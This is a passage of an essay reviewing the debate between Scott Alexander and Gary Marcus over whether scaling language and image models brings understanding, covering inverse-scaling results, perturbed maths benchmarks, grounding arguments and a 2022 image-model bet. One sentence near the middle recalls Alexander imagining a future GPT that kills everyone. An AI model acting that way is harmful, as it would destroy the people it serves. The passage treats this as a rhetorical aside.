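Alexander declined the bet in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* because he agreed that they would. He had predicted only that the next model would fix particular mistakes, so the bet would not have tested their disagreement. A better bet would have specified new questions in advance, along with the share that GPT-4 had to get right.

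He then argued that GPT's failures were weak evidence of what much larger models could do. He used an estimate he called "irresponsible", that the human brain has 100 trillion parameters, which would make GPT-2 roughly 100,000 times smaller than a brain and GPT-3 roughly 1,000 times smaller. GPT-2 reasoned badly and GPT-3 noticeably better, so he couldn't see how Marcus could conclude that no model of this kind would ever reason well. He asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, some later GPT shouldn't solve all of them.

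The percentages are invented, and two points fit both a curve that reaches 100% and one that levels off at 60%. The rise between them still shifts the burden of proof a little toward anyone who predicts that the curve will level off. Marcus's reason for predicting this was his theory about cognitive models.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed GPT's failures proved that purely statistical AI was a dead end. He quoted Alexander's post as calling them proof, but its current text refers to evidence instead. Marcus thought a very expensive experiment had produced enough failures to justify trying something else. He also cited the new BIG-bench paper, in which 442 authors found that language models improved with size on some tasks but not on others, and he wrote that the tasks without improvement were the wall.

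Alexander and Marcus also exchanged probabilities. Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first system most people accept as a general intelligence would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning, with additions such as sensors and longer inputs but no further paradigm shift. Marcus gave a 90% chance that the field needed a paradigm shift, and read Alexander as giving 60%. Both thought a shift more likely than not and differed only on how likely it was. Marcus also gave an 80% chance that symbol manipulation would be involved, and read Alexander as giving 34%. That 34% is too high, because it includes the 10% chance Alexander gave that the system would not descend from this kind of deep learning at all.

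Marcus accepted bets on both points. He also promised to admit on YouTube that he was wrong if GPT-10, with nothing changed but its size, could read novels, watch films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong user reported that it succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Alexander's pattern had held for another generation, although this rerun again used only problems the previous model had failed, all of which predated GPT-4. A later post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, credits more recent progress on such tasks to reasoning models, language models that have had a lot of extra reinforcement learning and can check their own work.

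### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In June 2022, a group of researchers began a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks would be hard to find if scaling reliably removed errors. The judges accepted eleven tasks on which performance generally fell as models grew, though they thought none deserved the first or second prize (Ian McKenzie and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

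In one task, the model has to give a famous quotation with a different last word. Larger models were more likely to give the original ending, because they had memorized the quotation better. In another, the model has to judge whether someone made a good decision. Suppose a man accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet loses $89 on average, so taking it was a bad decision. But in all the worked examples in the prompt, good decisions also turned out well. Larger models were more likely to learn the wrong rule, that a decision is good if the person wins.

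These results refute a simple version of Alexander's induction, in which a bigger model is better at everything. They also show why a bigger model sometimes does worse, since getting better at one thing, such as remembering quotations, can make it worse at another.

However, many of the declines didn't last. Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tried the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, which had used about five times as much computing power as the largest model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on the task about good decisions. Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models are large enough to detect a misleading pattern but not large enough to avoid following it. These results favour Alexander,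 though four tasks had not recovered and nobody could have predicted which ones would.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found a related effect in reasoning models. They varied how long a model reasoned before answering, rather than its size, and on some tasks longer reasoning lowered accuracy. For example, they might tell a model that someone has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Some models became more distracted by the probabilities the longer they reasoned.

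### Old problems with new numbers

Rewording a problem tests for memorised answers more directly than guessing what was in the training data. If a model has learned how to solve a problem, changing the names and numbers shouldn't affect its accuracy much.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school maths problems from the popular test GSM8K into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and scores varied from one set of numbers to another. Some small models lost several points, while OpenAI's GPT-4o lost almost none. On 100 problems, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, so the smallest drops could be due to chance. Memorisation seems to have inflated some weaker models' scores, but it can't explain most of the best models' performance.

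The researchers caused much larger drops by adding an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 points for the worst-affected model, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

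Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning, which is close to what Marcus had said about GPT-2. The size of o1-preview's drop supports Marcus, because the five kiwis being small doesn't change the count. But school problems rarely include a number that students aren't supposed to use, so a model might subtract the five because it has learned what test writers usually want. The better models also lost much less than the worst one, as Alexander would have expected.

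Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2025) used harder problems in *MATH-Perturb*. They took 279 of the most difficult questions from a set of competition problems and made two versions of each, one that can still be solved by the original method and one with a small change in wording that makes that method fail. On the second kind, OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13.

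Part of that drop came from the changed problems being harder. But Huang and colleagues also found that models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted the question. GPT-2 had done something similar in chess when it played a familiar queen move to a5. The reasoning models were solving far harder problems than GPT-2, and they still got most of the altered ones right.

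## Whether humanlike errors show a lack of understanding

According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), a paper that proposes a framework for defining understanding, Marcus and Davis chronicled "telltale mistakes" by GPT-3 that they took as signs that it lacked understanding. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus*, his 2022 reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarised Marcus's reasoning as he understood it: GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make, a system that could model the world would never make them, and so GPT can't model the world. Some critics put it more strongly. The *Introduction* to a discussion of AI in the journal *Zygon* calls a language model's answer about hands and fingers "alien" and says that no human would come up with it, even in an absent-minded or vindictive moment.

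The argument is that people don't make such mistakes, so anything that makes them lacks understanding. Alexander disputed both the premise and the inference.

### Asking people Marcus's questions

In June 2022 Surge AI, a company that uses people to evaluate language models for their developers, had its own workers complete five of Marcus's prompts.

| Prompt in brief | Answers published | Expected answer | Other answers |
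|---|---|---|---|
| What a lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit wears | 15 | 7 wore trousers | 6 chose the bathing suit, 2 avoided the choice |
| The language of someone from Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton | 5 for each town | 67% | 33% |
| Where the keys left in the pub are now | 10 | 50% still at the pub | 50% somewhere else |

In one worker's answer, a person who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Dothraki, a language from *Game of Thrones*. In another's, the keys were at the bottom of the ocean. Surge declared GPT-3 the winner in every round.

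The samples are small. Surge says that 15 people answered each prompt, but it printed fewer than 15 answers for four of the five prompts. If 5 people out of 10 moved the keys, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Surge also sells this kind of testing. Even so, 40% of these workers chose the bathing suit, as GPT-3 did, so anyone who fails GPT-3 for that answer would have to fail them too.

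But several of those workers were plainly joking. One thought the bathing suit might keep the jury's mind off the evidence, and another hoped the judge wouldn't hold the lawyer in contempt. A third had the lawyer postpone the hearing and go to the beach. The jokes depend on knowing what people wear to court. When the original GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in a bathing suit, a bailiff simply escorted him to the courtroom. Nothing in the text suggests that this was deadpan humour, though it might have been.

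Surge also picked prompts that leave room for imagination. It didn't test the prompts about trophies or grape juice, where the models' mistakes were harder to excuse. So Marcus's critics can show that people give some of the answers he counted as failures, but not that they give the worst ones.

Alexander put Marcus's questions to "the local five-year-old", who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. Those percentages would fit the 15 prompts he had rerun in June, in which case the child scored one and a half questions higher. He pointed out that young children reason worse than adults but aren't missing a part of the brain, and he asked whether this child could model the world.

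Asking one child a few questions can't show whether she or GPT-3 reasons better, but Alexander needed only one person who clearly understands a lot about the world and still does badly on the test. The child qualifies, because we have plenty of other evidence of her understanding, such as her finding her shoes or hiding a biscuit. There was much less evidence of that kind for GPT-3, so a similar score is a better reason to doubt GPT-3's understanding than hers.

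Adults make better examples, because they can often state the rule they are breaking. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet people often mistake numbers like 798 for odd ones. People also agree that every three-sided polygon is a triangle, but they leave out the lopsided ones when they pick triangles from a set of pictures, and some insisted that those weren't really triangles.

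Alexander's example was the Linda problem. Psychologists describe a woman in a way that suggests she is a feminist, then ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Nobody concludes that these people don't know what a bank teller is. Someone who understands a subject can therefore still make silly mistakes about it, so a critic can't infer a lack of understanding from such mistakes without adding something about how often they occur or what causes them.

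### Skimming readers and reluctant peasants

Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* gave Alexander another kind of evidence. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong with GPT-2's samples even when asked to look. She noticed the same weakness in herself. A sample about Spanish history seemed obviously absurd to her because the subject interested her, but one about video games, which didn't interest her, looked fine.

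She thought people also write this way. She quoted Robin Hanson, a professor who had graded essays for eighteen years and believed that the median student mostly learns which words go together. He wrote that most students get an exam question wrong when the right answer differs from the one those associations suggest.

Alexander took her essay to mean that most adults will make GPT-like mistakes, or overlook them, unless they concentrate. But someone who overlooks a unicorn with four horns while skimming wouldn't necessarily write about one. Hanson's description of his students is closer to the evidence Alexander needed, although it was an impression rather than a measurement.

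Constantin also thought machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning, a distinction Alexander wanted to blur. If she was right, people on autopilot still have an ability that GPT-2 lacks, even though they aren't using it.

Alexander answered that people have world models only in a loose sense. They have "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to one when they work well. He suspected that the brain begins by predicting simple patterns and adds layers of abstraction until some of them resemble logic. He had three reasons:

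- After an injury, one part of the brain can usually take over from another, so the parts probably don't depend on very different designs.
- People have a fairly consistent brain area for reading, though writing is too recent for evolution to have produced one.
- The roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans were enough to enlarge the brain but probably not to invent a new kind.

Alexander offered these only as reasons to take the idea seriously, and put his confidence at "close to 50-50". Models that reason at length before answering have since given the idea some support. As a commenter on one of his later Astral Codex Ten posts pointed out, writing down the steps of a problem is much like deliberate thought, and companies got models to do it without inventing a completely new kind of system.

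Alexander's last examples were Uzbek peasants whom the psychologist Alexander Luria had interviewed in the Soviet Union. Luria told one of them that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander concluded that people learn to solve such problems from a culture with a tradition of abstract thought, rather than starting out able to solve them.

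The peasant, though, declined the question rather than giving a wrong answer such as "black." He also said that he would be persuaded by an old man who had been there and seen a white bear. That is a sensible rule about whom to believe, and applying it takes some reasoning.

A second exchange supports Alexander's argument better. Luria said there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German city had any. The peasant said a large city should have camels. When Luria asked what would follow if there were none in all of Germany, the peasant said that if the place was a village, it probably had no room for them. He ignored the premise and reasoned from what he knew about towns, so he did fail the exercise.

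If we excuse the first peasant because he didn't accept Luria's terms, we should sometimes excuse GPT-3 too, since Marcus rarely told it that this was a test. But the peasants gave reasons that showed what they had understood, while GPT-3 usually just continued the story.

### Correcting a mistake, and finding its cause

A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to the comparison with the five-year-old. The reader wrote that she gets the answer right if someone explains her mistake and asks again, while GPT-3 will repeat the mistake. Another reader replied that GPT-3 would have a decent chance of answering correctly if a user put the question, the wrong answer and an explanation into the prompt.

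Someone then tried this a few ways with the prompt in which Jack already has a top, adding a note that the top was a child's toy. GPT-3 still wrote that Jack would "like a bottom" and then explained that the top was a piece of clothing, contradicting the note. This was one person's attempt on one question, and nobody reported trying a similar correction with the five-year-old.

GPT-3 doesn't retain lessons, as the objection says, but it is possible to understand a lesson without retaining it. Someone with severe amnesia may follow an explanation and forget it within the hour. Whether GPT-3 could use a correction while it was still in the prompt matters more, and in Jack's case it couldn't.

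It is also hard to tell from an answer alone how a model reached it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test on which Google's BERT did nearly as well as people. One question gives an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose which statement fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it isn't.

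Other researchers found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right choice. When they changed the questions so that these clues no longer worked, BERT's score dropped to about the level of random guessing, because it had been relying on them.

Mitchell and Krakauer conclude that tests that are reliable for people may not be reliable for language models, because a model can learn correlations that no person would notice. This weakens Alexander's comparison of GPT-3 to a five-year-old, since the two could get similar scores in quite different ways. It also weakens Marcus's lists, because an answer that would reveal confusion in a person might come from a model continuing the prompt as a joke. Researchers can sometimes find out which explanation is right by looking inside the network, as they did with networks that learned Othello and chess, but nobody had done this for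 GPT-3's answer about the bathing suit.

### Fluent speech without much meaning

In the Slate Star Codex post *Wordy Wernicke's* (2020), Alexander responded to a commenter who felt there was something alien about GPT-3's perfect but not quite sensible language. He pointed out that a brain injury can make a person talk in a similar way.

In his account, which he admits is oversimplified, Broca's area of the brain handles the structure and flow of speech, and Wernicke's area handles meaning. A patient with damage to Broca's area might say "Want food!", which makes sense but isn't fluent. A patient with damage to Wernicke's area speaks with normal rhythm and structure but makes little or no sense, a condition called Wernicke's aphasia.

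Alexander was inclined to think that we can't learn anything useful about GPT-3 from the comparison, since GPT-3 already made more sense than such a patient. The comparison does show that people can produce fluent nonsense too. But it doesn't help him argue that nonsense isn't evidence of poor understanding, because these patients often do understand poorly. A commenter who had worked with many of them said that their comprehension is significantly impaired, and that everything they say feels sensible to them.

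The commenter gave the man in Alexander's video less than a 50% chance of consistently answering questions like "Is 3 bigger than 4?" But if the man only had to point to the bigger of two objects, he would probably be right almost every time after an example or two. A therapist can check this way whether a patient has lost an idea or only the words for it. Nobody could run the same check on GPT-3, because it worked only with text.

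### The children, the chemists and the angels

Many critics think a model's real problem is that it has only words, whatever mistakes it makes. They say its words lack grounding, the link between a word and the thing it refers to. Alexander made fun of this idea in *Meaningful*, a 2019 story on Slate Star Codex.

Two children read an AI's sentence about boys splashing each other until they are sopping wet. One child says that the AI understands what water is. The other says that it knows only which words tend to appear near each other. Two chemists are watching the children, and two angels are watching the chemists.

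| Who supposedly doesn't understand water | What they know | What the critic says they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Which words go with "water" | How water looks and feels |
| The children | How water looks, feels and tastes | Its chemistry |
| The chemists | Its chemistry | Whatever lies beneath the chemistry |

One of the chemists suspects that there are deeper levels they can't reach. An angel answers that the chemist has only a placeholder for them, like someone who can reply "Polo!" to "Marco!" but knows nothing about medieval trade with the East. At the end God, alone in the highest heaven, admires the pretty patterns a simple computer-like system is making.

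Each critic can make the same objection to the previous one that the second child made to the AI, that it knows only how some things go together. In the comments, Alexander said he was arguing against the idea of grounding. He agreed that someone can match one kind of knowledge to another, such as words to sensations, but denied that any kind was the "Real Thing" that the others had to connect to.

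One reader accepted much of this but thought GPT-2 did not grasp that text is about something. A person who reads an arithmetic textbook treats it as instructions for adding numbers, while GPT-2 treats it as more text to imitate. The reader predicted that even a very advanced GPT would learn nothing about addition from a book with no worked examples. Another reader doubted that most people could learn addition from such a book either. GPT-3 later used "farduddle" correctly after reading its definition, which suggests that it could treat at least a short text in its prompt as instructions.

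### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the case for grounding more carefully. They call the observable part of language, such as letters or sounds, its form. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the expressions in a language and the intentions people use them to convey. For example, the words "Open the window!" are paired with the speaker's wish to have a particular window open. Understanding an expression means working out the intention from the words. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't learn this relation, however much text it gets, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intentions.

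They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers on separate desert islands telegraph each other. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, although it knows no English, learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and replies in that speaker's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages have had that reply before. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same request, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

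Alexander's story doesn't fully answer this argument, because Bender and Koller need only something outside language, not a final reality of the kind he denied. The child meets that requirement, since she can fetch a glass of water when someone asks for one, even if she has never heard of hydrogen. She has words, sensations and a link between them, while GPT-2 had only words. Alexander accepted that such links exist. He disagrees with Bender and Koller mostly about whether a system needs one before we can say it understands.

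A commenter on *Meaningful* suggested a practical way to test whether a computer knows what a word means, by seeing if it can pick out a picture that someone describes. Programs trained on captioned pictures can do this. Alexander would call this ability one more correlation, but Bender and Koller's argument wouldn't apply to these programs in the same way, because they have trained on more than text.

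Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test because it can't connect its words to the world. GPT-2's reply about the bear fits that prediction, though the octopus had heard only two people chatting and GPT-2 was trained on far more varied text. If a larger model gave good advice about bears, that would count against the prediction but not against their definition, by which a text-only model has no access to meaning whatever text it produces. Under that definition, wrong answers can't be what shows that a model lacks understanding, because the same conclusion would follow if its answers were right.

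### Translating nonsense words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested how much language models can work out about a situation from form alone. They replaced nearly all the content words in a text with invented ones, but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ing". Then they asked the models to translate the result into English.

The sentence "He dragged a second chair", from an unpublished text, became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". On its own, the altered sentence could mean almost anything. Given the surrounding paragraph, which was also full of invented words, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

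They also used a sports article on the day it came out, so the model could not have trained on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" meant 88 receptions for 884 yards in American football. But it named the wrong teams and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth", nearly the opposite.

In another test, OpenAI's o3 translated a question about whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. It produced a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers put back the word "Netherlands", the translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef and was otherwise mostly right.

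Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose these examples as illustrations and say that a full account of their results is still to come. Agüera y Arcas also works for Google, which makes Gemini. Still, the examples are hard to explain if, as the *Zygon* article puts it, language models only stitch together words that often occur near each other. Nobody had used "dwushed" before, so the models must be using more abstract patterns.

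They suggest that the form of a text contains far more information about the situation it describes than most people would guess, though they don't refute Bender and Koller, who could reply that the model has only turned one piece of text into another. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is part of intelligence, not an alternative to it, much as Alexander had argued about GPT-2 in 2019. They think people manage rigorous logic and mathematics with the help of tools such as written numbers, diagrams and language.

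### The devil's case against people

Alexander returned to the argument from mistakes in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a satire published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025. God and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, appear on a show hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to debate whether humans are intelligent. Iblis has collected conversations in which people fail.

A man can solve a type of maths problem he learned at school but gets confused by an unfamiliar one that needs the same method. Someone else doesn't realise that two things weighing a pound each weigh the same, and Iblis says he is just matching superficial features such as the word "bricks". A woman with a PhD draws a poor map of Europe from memory. Iblis adds that scaling up chimpanzee brains has failed and that biological intelligence is "hitting a wall".

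God makes the same excuses as AI companies. He says that people can hold only about seven things in mind without a scratchpad, that the question was badly worded, and that newer versions do better. He also complains that Iblis keeps "testing, poking, prodding, until something snaps".

The satire works well against anyone who treats a few striking failures as proof that a language model doesn't understand, since the same method would show that nobody understands anything. But it doesn't show that language models do understand. Iblis loses the argument because we already know that people understand things, not because God's excuses are good, and whether language models understand is still in dispute.

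Marcus can also avoid Iblis's position by relying on the pattern of the failures. He said in 2020 that GPT-2 failed unpredictably on questions much like those it got right. People also fail this way, as with the number 798, but they can usually check their answer against a rule they know. Researchers can test whether a model can do the same, and the result may differ between models.

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who study language processing by computer. It asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, and 51% agreed while 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. People do well with little data and a clear idea of causes, while language models do well where there is an enormous written record.

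In *Somewhat Contra Marcus*, Alexander had also considered that he might be wrong and that language models might not do what people do. He thought they might be powerful and dangerous anyway. He imagined alien archaeologists finding that a future GPT had killed everyone, and deciding that it was never truly intelligent because it had only matched patterns in the careers of Alexander the Great and Caesar. He also recalled Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. Deep Blue became that good at chess but couldn't even play checkers.

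## The 2022 bet on image models and the victory claimed too early

In June 2022 Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that within three years image programs would get past mistakes in combining the parts of a prompt, such as putting lipstick on an astronaut when asked for a fox wearing lipstick. Such mistakes are easier to identify in a picture than in a language model's written answer, where readers often can't tell whether the answer comes from understanding, luck or a joke. Three months after the bet, Alexander announced that he had won, but he then had to retract the claim.

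### Alexander's stained-glass windows

DALL-E 2 is an OpenAI program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Alexander borrowed a friend's access to it because he wanted a twelve-part stained-glass window showing the virtues of rationality. He described the results in the Astral Codex Ten post *a guide to asking robots to design*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as audio on May 31, 2022.

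Dignified, traditional subjects worked best. DALL-E 2 produced a beautiful window of the astronomer Tycho Brahe with his telescope. But when Alexander added Brahe's pet moose to the request, the style became more modern and Brahe began to look like Santa Claus. Changing the moose to a reindeer put Brahe in a red and white cap. Alexander also asked for the medieval philosopher William of Ockham with a razor, and DALL-E 2 gave him a huge beard. Alexander guessed that most of its training pictures of people with razors were shaving advertisements.

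The window for scholarship was the hardest. Alexander wanted it to show Alexandra Elbakyan, who created the research-paper site Sci-Hub, in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. He wanted the whole picture to be stained glass, but DALL-E 2 drew libraries with stained-glass windows. None of the first pictures had a key in the raven's mouth.

Alexander concluded that DALL-E 2 couldn't separate style from subject, and that every object in a scene affected all the others. He didn't think these faults were inherent to AI art. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of them, and expected them to go away with "a few months of future research."

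### Why DALL-E 2 put things in the wrong place

DALL-E 2's text encoder turns a caption into a list of numbers, and the rest of the program generates a picture to fit them. If two captions produce nearly the same numbers, DALL-E 2 will draw much the same pictures for both.

The encoder came from CLIP, an earlier program that OpenAI trained to match captions with pictures in batches. Suppose a batch contains pictures of a dog on a beach, a plate of pasta and a red cube on a blue sphere. The word "cube" in a caption is enough to identify the right picture. Which object is red would matter only if the batch also contained a blue cube on a red sphere, and that rarely happens.

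A program can therefore do well at this matching while treating each caption as a "bag of words", an unordered list, as a commenter on a newsletter post by Marcus (2022) explained. The simplest encoder of this kind would give every word its own numbers and add them up:

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

Both captions have the same total, so no later stage could tell them apart. CLIP is more complicated and can use word order, but its training did little to reward this. Alexander thought DALL-E 2 did better than chance at putting a sphere on top of a cube, so it probably didn't ignore word order completely.

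A program that picks up the words of a caption but not the relations between them will tend to draw whatever arrangement is common in its training pictures. That fits what Alexander saw, since libraries usually have windows and an old man with a reindeer is usually Santa Claus. Surge AI later asked for a red cat sitting on a blue dog, with a black pig flying in the sky. None of the pictures it published had a blue dog, and the things in the sky were birds and planes.

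When Marcus said that deep learning had hit a wall, he mainly meant its trouble with compositionality. In *Horse rides astronaut*, an essay on image models, he admitted that the pictures amazed even "a hardened skeptic like myself". But he found that DALL-E 2 struggled to distinguish an astronaut riding a horse from a horse riding an astronaut.

Marcus had already tested DALL-E 2 with Ernest Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They tried 14 prompts, deliberately much harder than the ones in circulation at the time, and collected ten pictures for each (*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, 2022). At least one picture was completely right for 5 of the prompts, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. DALL-E 2 therefore scored 36% by the standard Alexander's bet used, under which one correct picture per prompt was enough, and 0% if every picture had to be right.

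### Vitor's objection and the terms of the bet

A reader called Vitor thought Alexander was being naive. He commented on Astral Codex Ten that the central issue was DALL-E's trouble with meanings that require "an actual internal world model". He thought language models had the same fault and did well only on requests that leave plenty of room for interpretation, such as poems. He considered the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

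Vitor also reminded Alexander that in 2020 he had talked of GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters arriving in about two years. Alexander replied that models had reached 10 trillion and were still growing. Vitor looked into this and reported that those models weren't dense networks like GPT, so their parameter counts made them look more impressive than they were. Alexander argued more broadly that newer models had solved almost all the supposedly fundamental flaws of GPT-3, and that "you really do just need scale."

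Alexander offered to bet $100 that an AI program would draw the raven picture correctly before 2025. Vitor wanted a wider test, with three successes out of five similarly complicated prompts. The change may have saved Alexander $100, because the Google model's picture he evaluated in December 2024 still failed the raven prompt.

Each of the five prompts gave a style, a main figure and a further detail. The first began "A stained glass picture of a woman in a library".

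| Main figure | Style | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in a library | Stained glass picture | "with a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth" |
| A man in a factory | Oil painting | "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" |
| A child | Digital art picture | "riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert" |
| An astronaut in space | 3D render | "holding a fox wearing lipstick" |
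| A farmer in a cathedral | Pixel art | "holding a red basketball" |

On June 1, 2025, the two men would give these prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one picture had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. (Surge AI's article on the bet gives the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's original terms and his 2025 post both say $100.)

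If they disagreed about the result, Gwern would judge it, with another reader, Cassander, as his substitute. If they couldn't get access to the best model, they would look at its public demonstrations, and neither would pay unless the other was obviously right.

The prompts suited Vitor's objection because most of them describe something unusual, such as "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat". Cats rarely wear top hats, so a program that goes by what is typical will tend to put the hat on the man. But another reader noticed that the grammar also allows this reading. Similarly, the astronaut in another prompt could be the one wearing lipstick. The bet's terms didn't specify whether such readings counted.

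### What the winning rule measures

Let q be the chance that any single picture is completely right. A model fails a prompt only if all ten pictures are wrong, so:

chance of passing a prompt = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If one picture in ten is right on average, the model passes a prompt 65% of the time and has a 77% chance of passing at least three prompts out of five. The table shows the same calculation for other values of q, and the chance of winning if the rule had allowed only one picture per prompt.

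| Chance that one picture is right | Chance of passing a prompt | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning with one picture per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Alexander could therefore win with a model that got nine out of ten pictures wrong. The bet tested whether a model could ever produce the right scene, but barely tested how reliably it could do so.

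This calculation assumes that the prompts are equally hard and that the pictures succeed or fail independently. If a model can't pass two of the five prompts, it has to pass all three of the others. If it gets one picture in ten right on those, it would do so only 28% of the time.

Ten attempts also make a lucky success more likely. A program that reliably draws a man in a factory looking at a cat, but puts the hat on one of them at random regardless of what the sentence says, would get at least one of ten pictures right 99.9% of the time. One way to detect this is to also ask for a man in a top hat looking at a cat and check that the hat moves, but the bet had no such control.

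In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, Vitor later agreed that the rule made the bet too easy for the AI by counting only its best picture. He said he had realised this shortly after making the bet but wouldn't pull out over it. He never saw the bet as a scientific test, but as a way to make his intuitions more precise and to make it harder for anyone to change the criteria later.

### Google's Imagen and the robots

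Google announced the image model Imagen in May 2022, but the public couldn't use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 237*, Alexander asked for help getting his prompts into Imagen or PARTI, another Google model. A reader who worked at Google got permission to run them.

Alexander reported the scores in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released on September 13. DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion each got 0 out of 5. PARTI got 2 and drew a correct picture for a third prompt on the eleventh try, one try too late. Imagen got 3. Alexander said he had forgotten to test Midjourney, another new model.

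Imagen didn't draw people, for safety reasons, so the Google employee had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Alexander wrote in 2025 that he and Vitor had agreed to this. But Vitor complained that year that Alexander, without consulting him, had changed the terms to get around the models' limitations and had claimed victory. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

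Using robots also changed the test. It made the farmer prompt harder, since it isn't clear what a robot farmer looks like. It may have made the cat prompt easier, because top hats are more closely associated with men than with robots.

Alexander passed Imagen on the cat, the llama and the basketball. He failed it on the raven and the fox, though he thought the fox picture included an attempt at lipstick. He was generous in passing the farmer, accepting a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt" at one and blaming the robot rule for the rest. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, refusing to count its farmer in front of a cathedral because the prompt said "in".

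He said Imagen had improved enough at compositionality to win the bet, though he didn't claim it had mastered it. He considered this some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" could be enough. He also noted that Google had announced Imagen before he made the bet, so a model that could win it had probably already existed.

Even a clear win would have been fairly weak evidence for scaling, because Imagen wasn't just a larger DALL-E 2. The commenter who explained the bag-of-words problem pointed out that Imagen takes its text encoder from a large language model trained on ordinary prose. Such a model picks up grammar, as GPT-2 had, and its training text includes many detailed descriptions of scenes from novels and news articles. If this was why Imagen did better, its success would support Alexander's guess in May that a better language model would help. It would also suggest that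 DALL-E 2's failures came partly from one badly suited component, which is a smaller obstacle than the missing world model Vitor had in mind.

### Surge AI's raters look at the pictures

Many readers told Alexander that Imagen hadn't got the pictures quite right. Edwin Chen of Surge AI then had ten of his company's workers judge whether each picture matched its prompt.

| Prompt, with a robot for the person | Alexander | Surge AI's raters |
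|---|---|---|
| Raven with a key | Fail | Fail: the raven wasn't on the shoulder and had no key in its mouth |
| Cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass: 9 of 10 accepted the best picture |
| Llama with a bell on its tail | Pass | Split: 5 of 10 accepted the best picture |
| Fox wearing lipstick | Fail | Fail: nobody accepted any picture |
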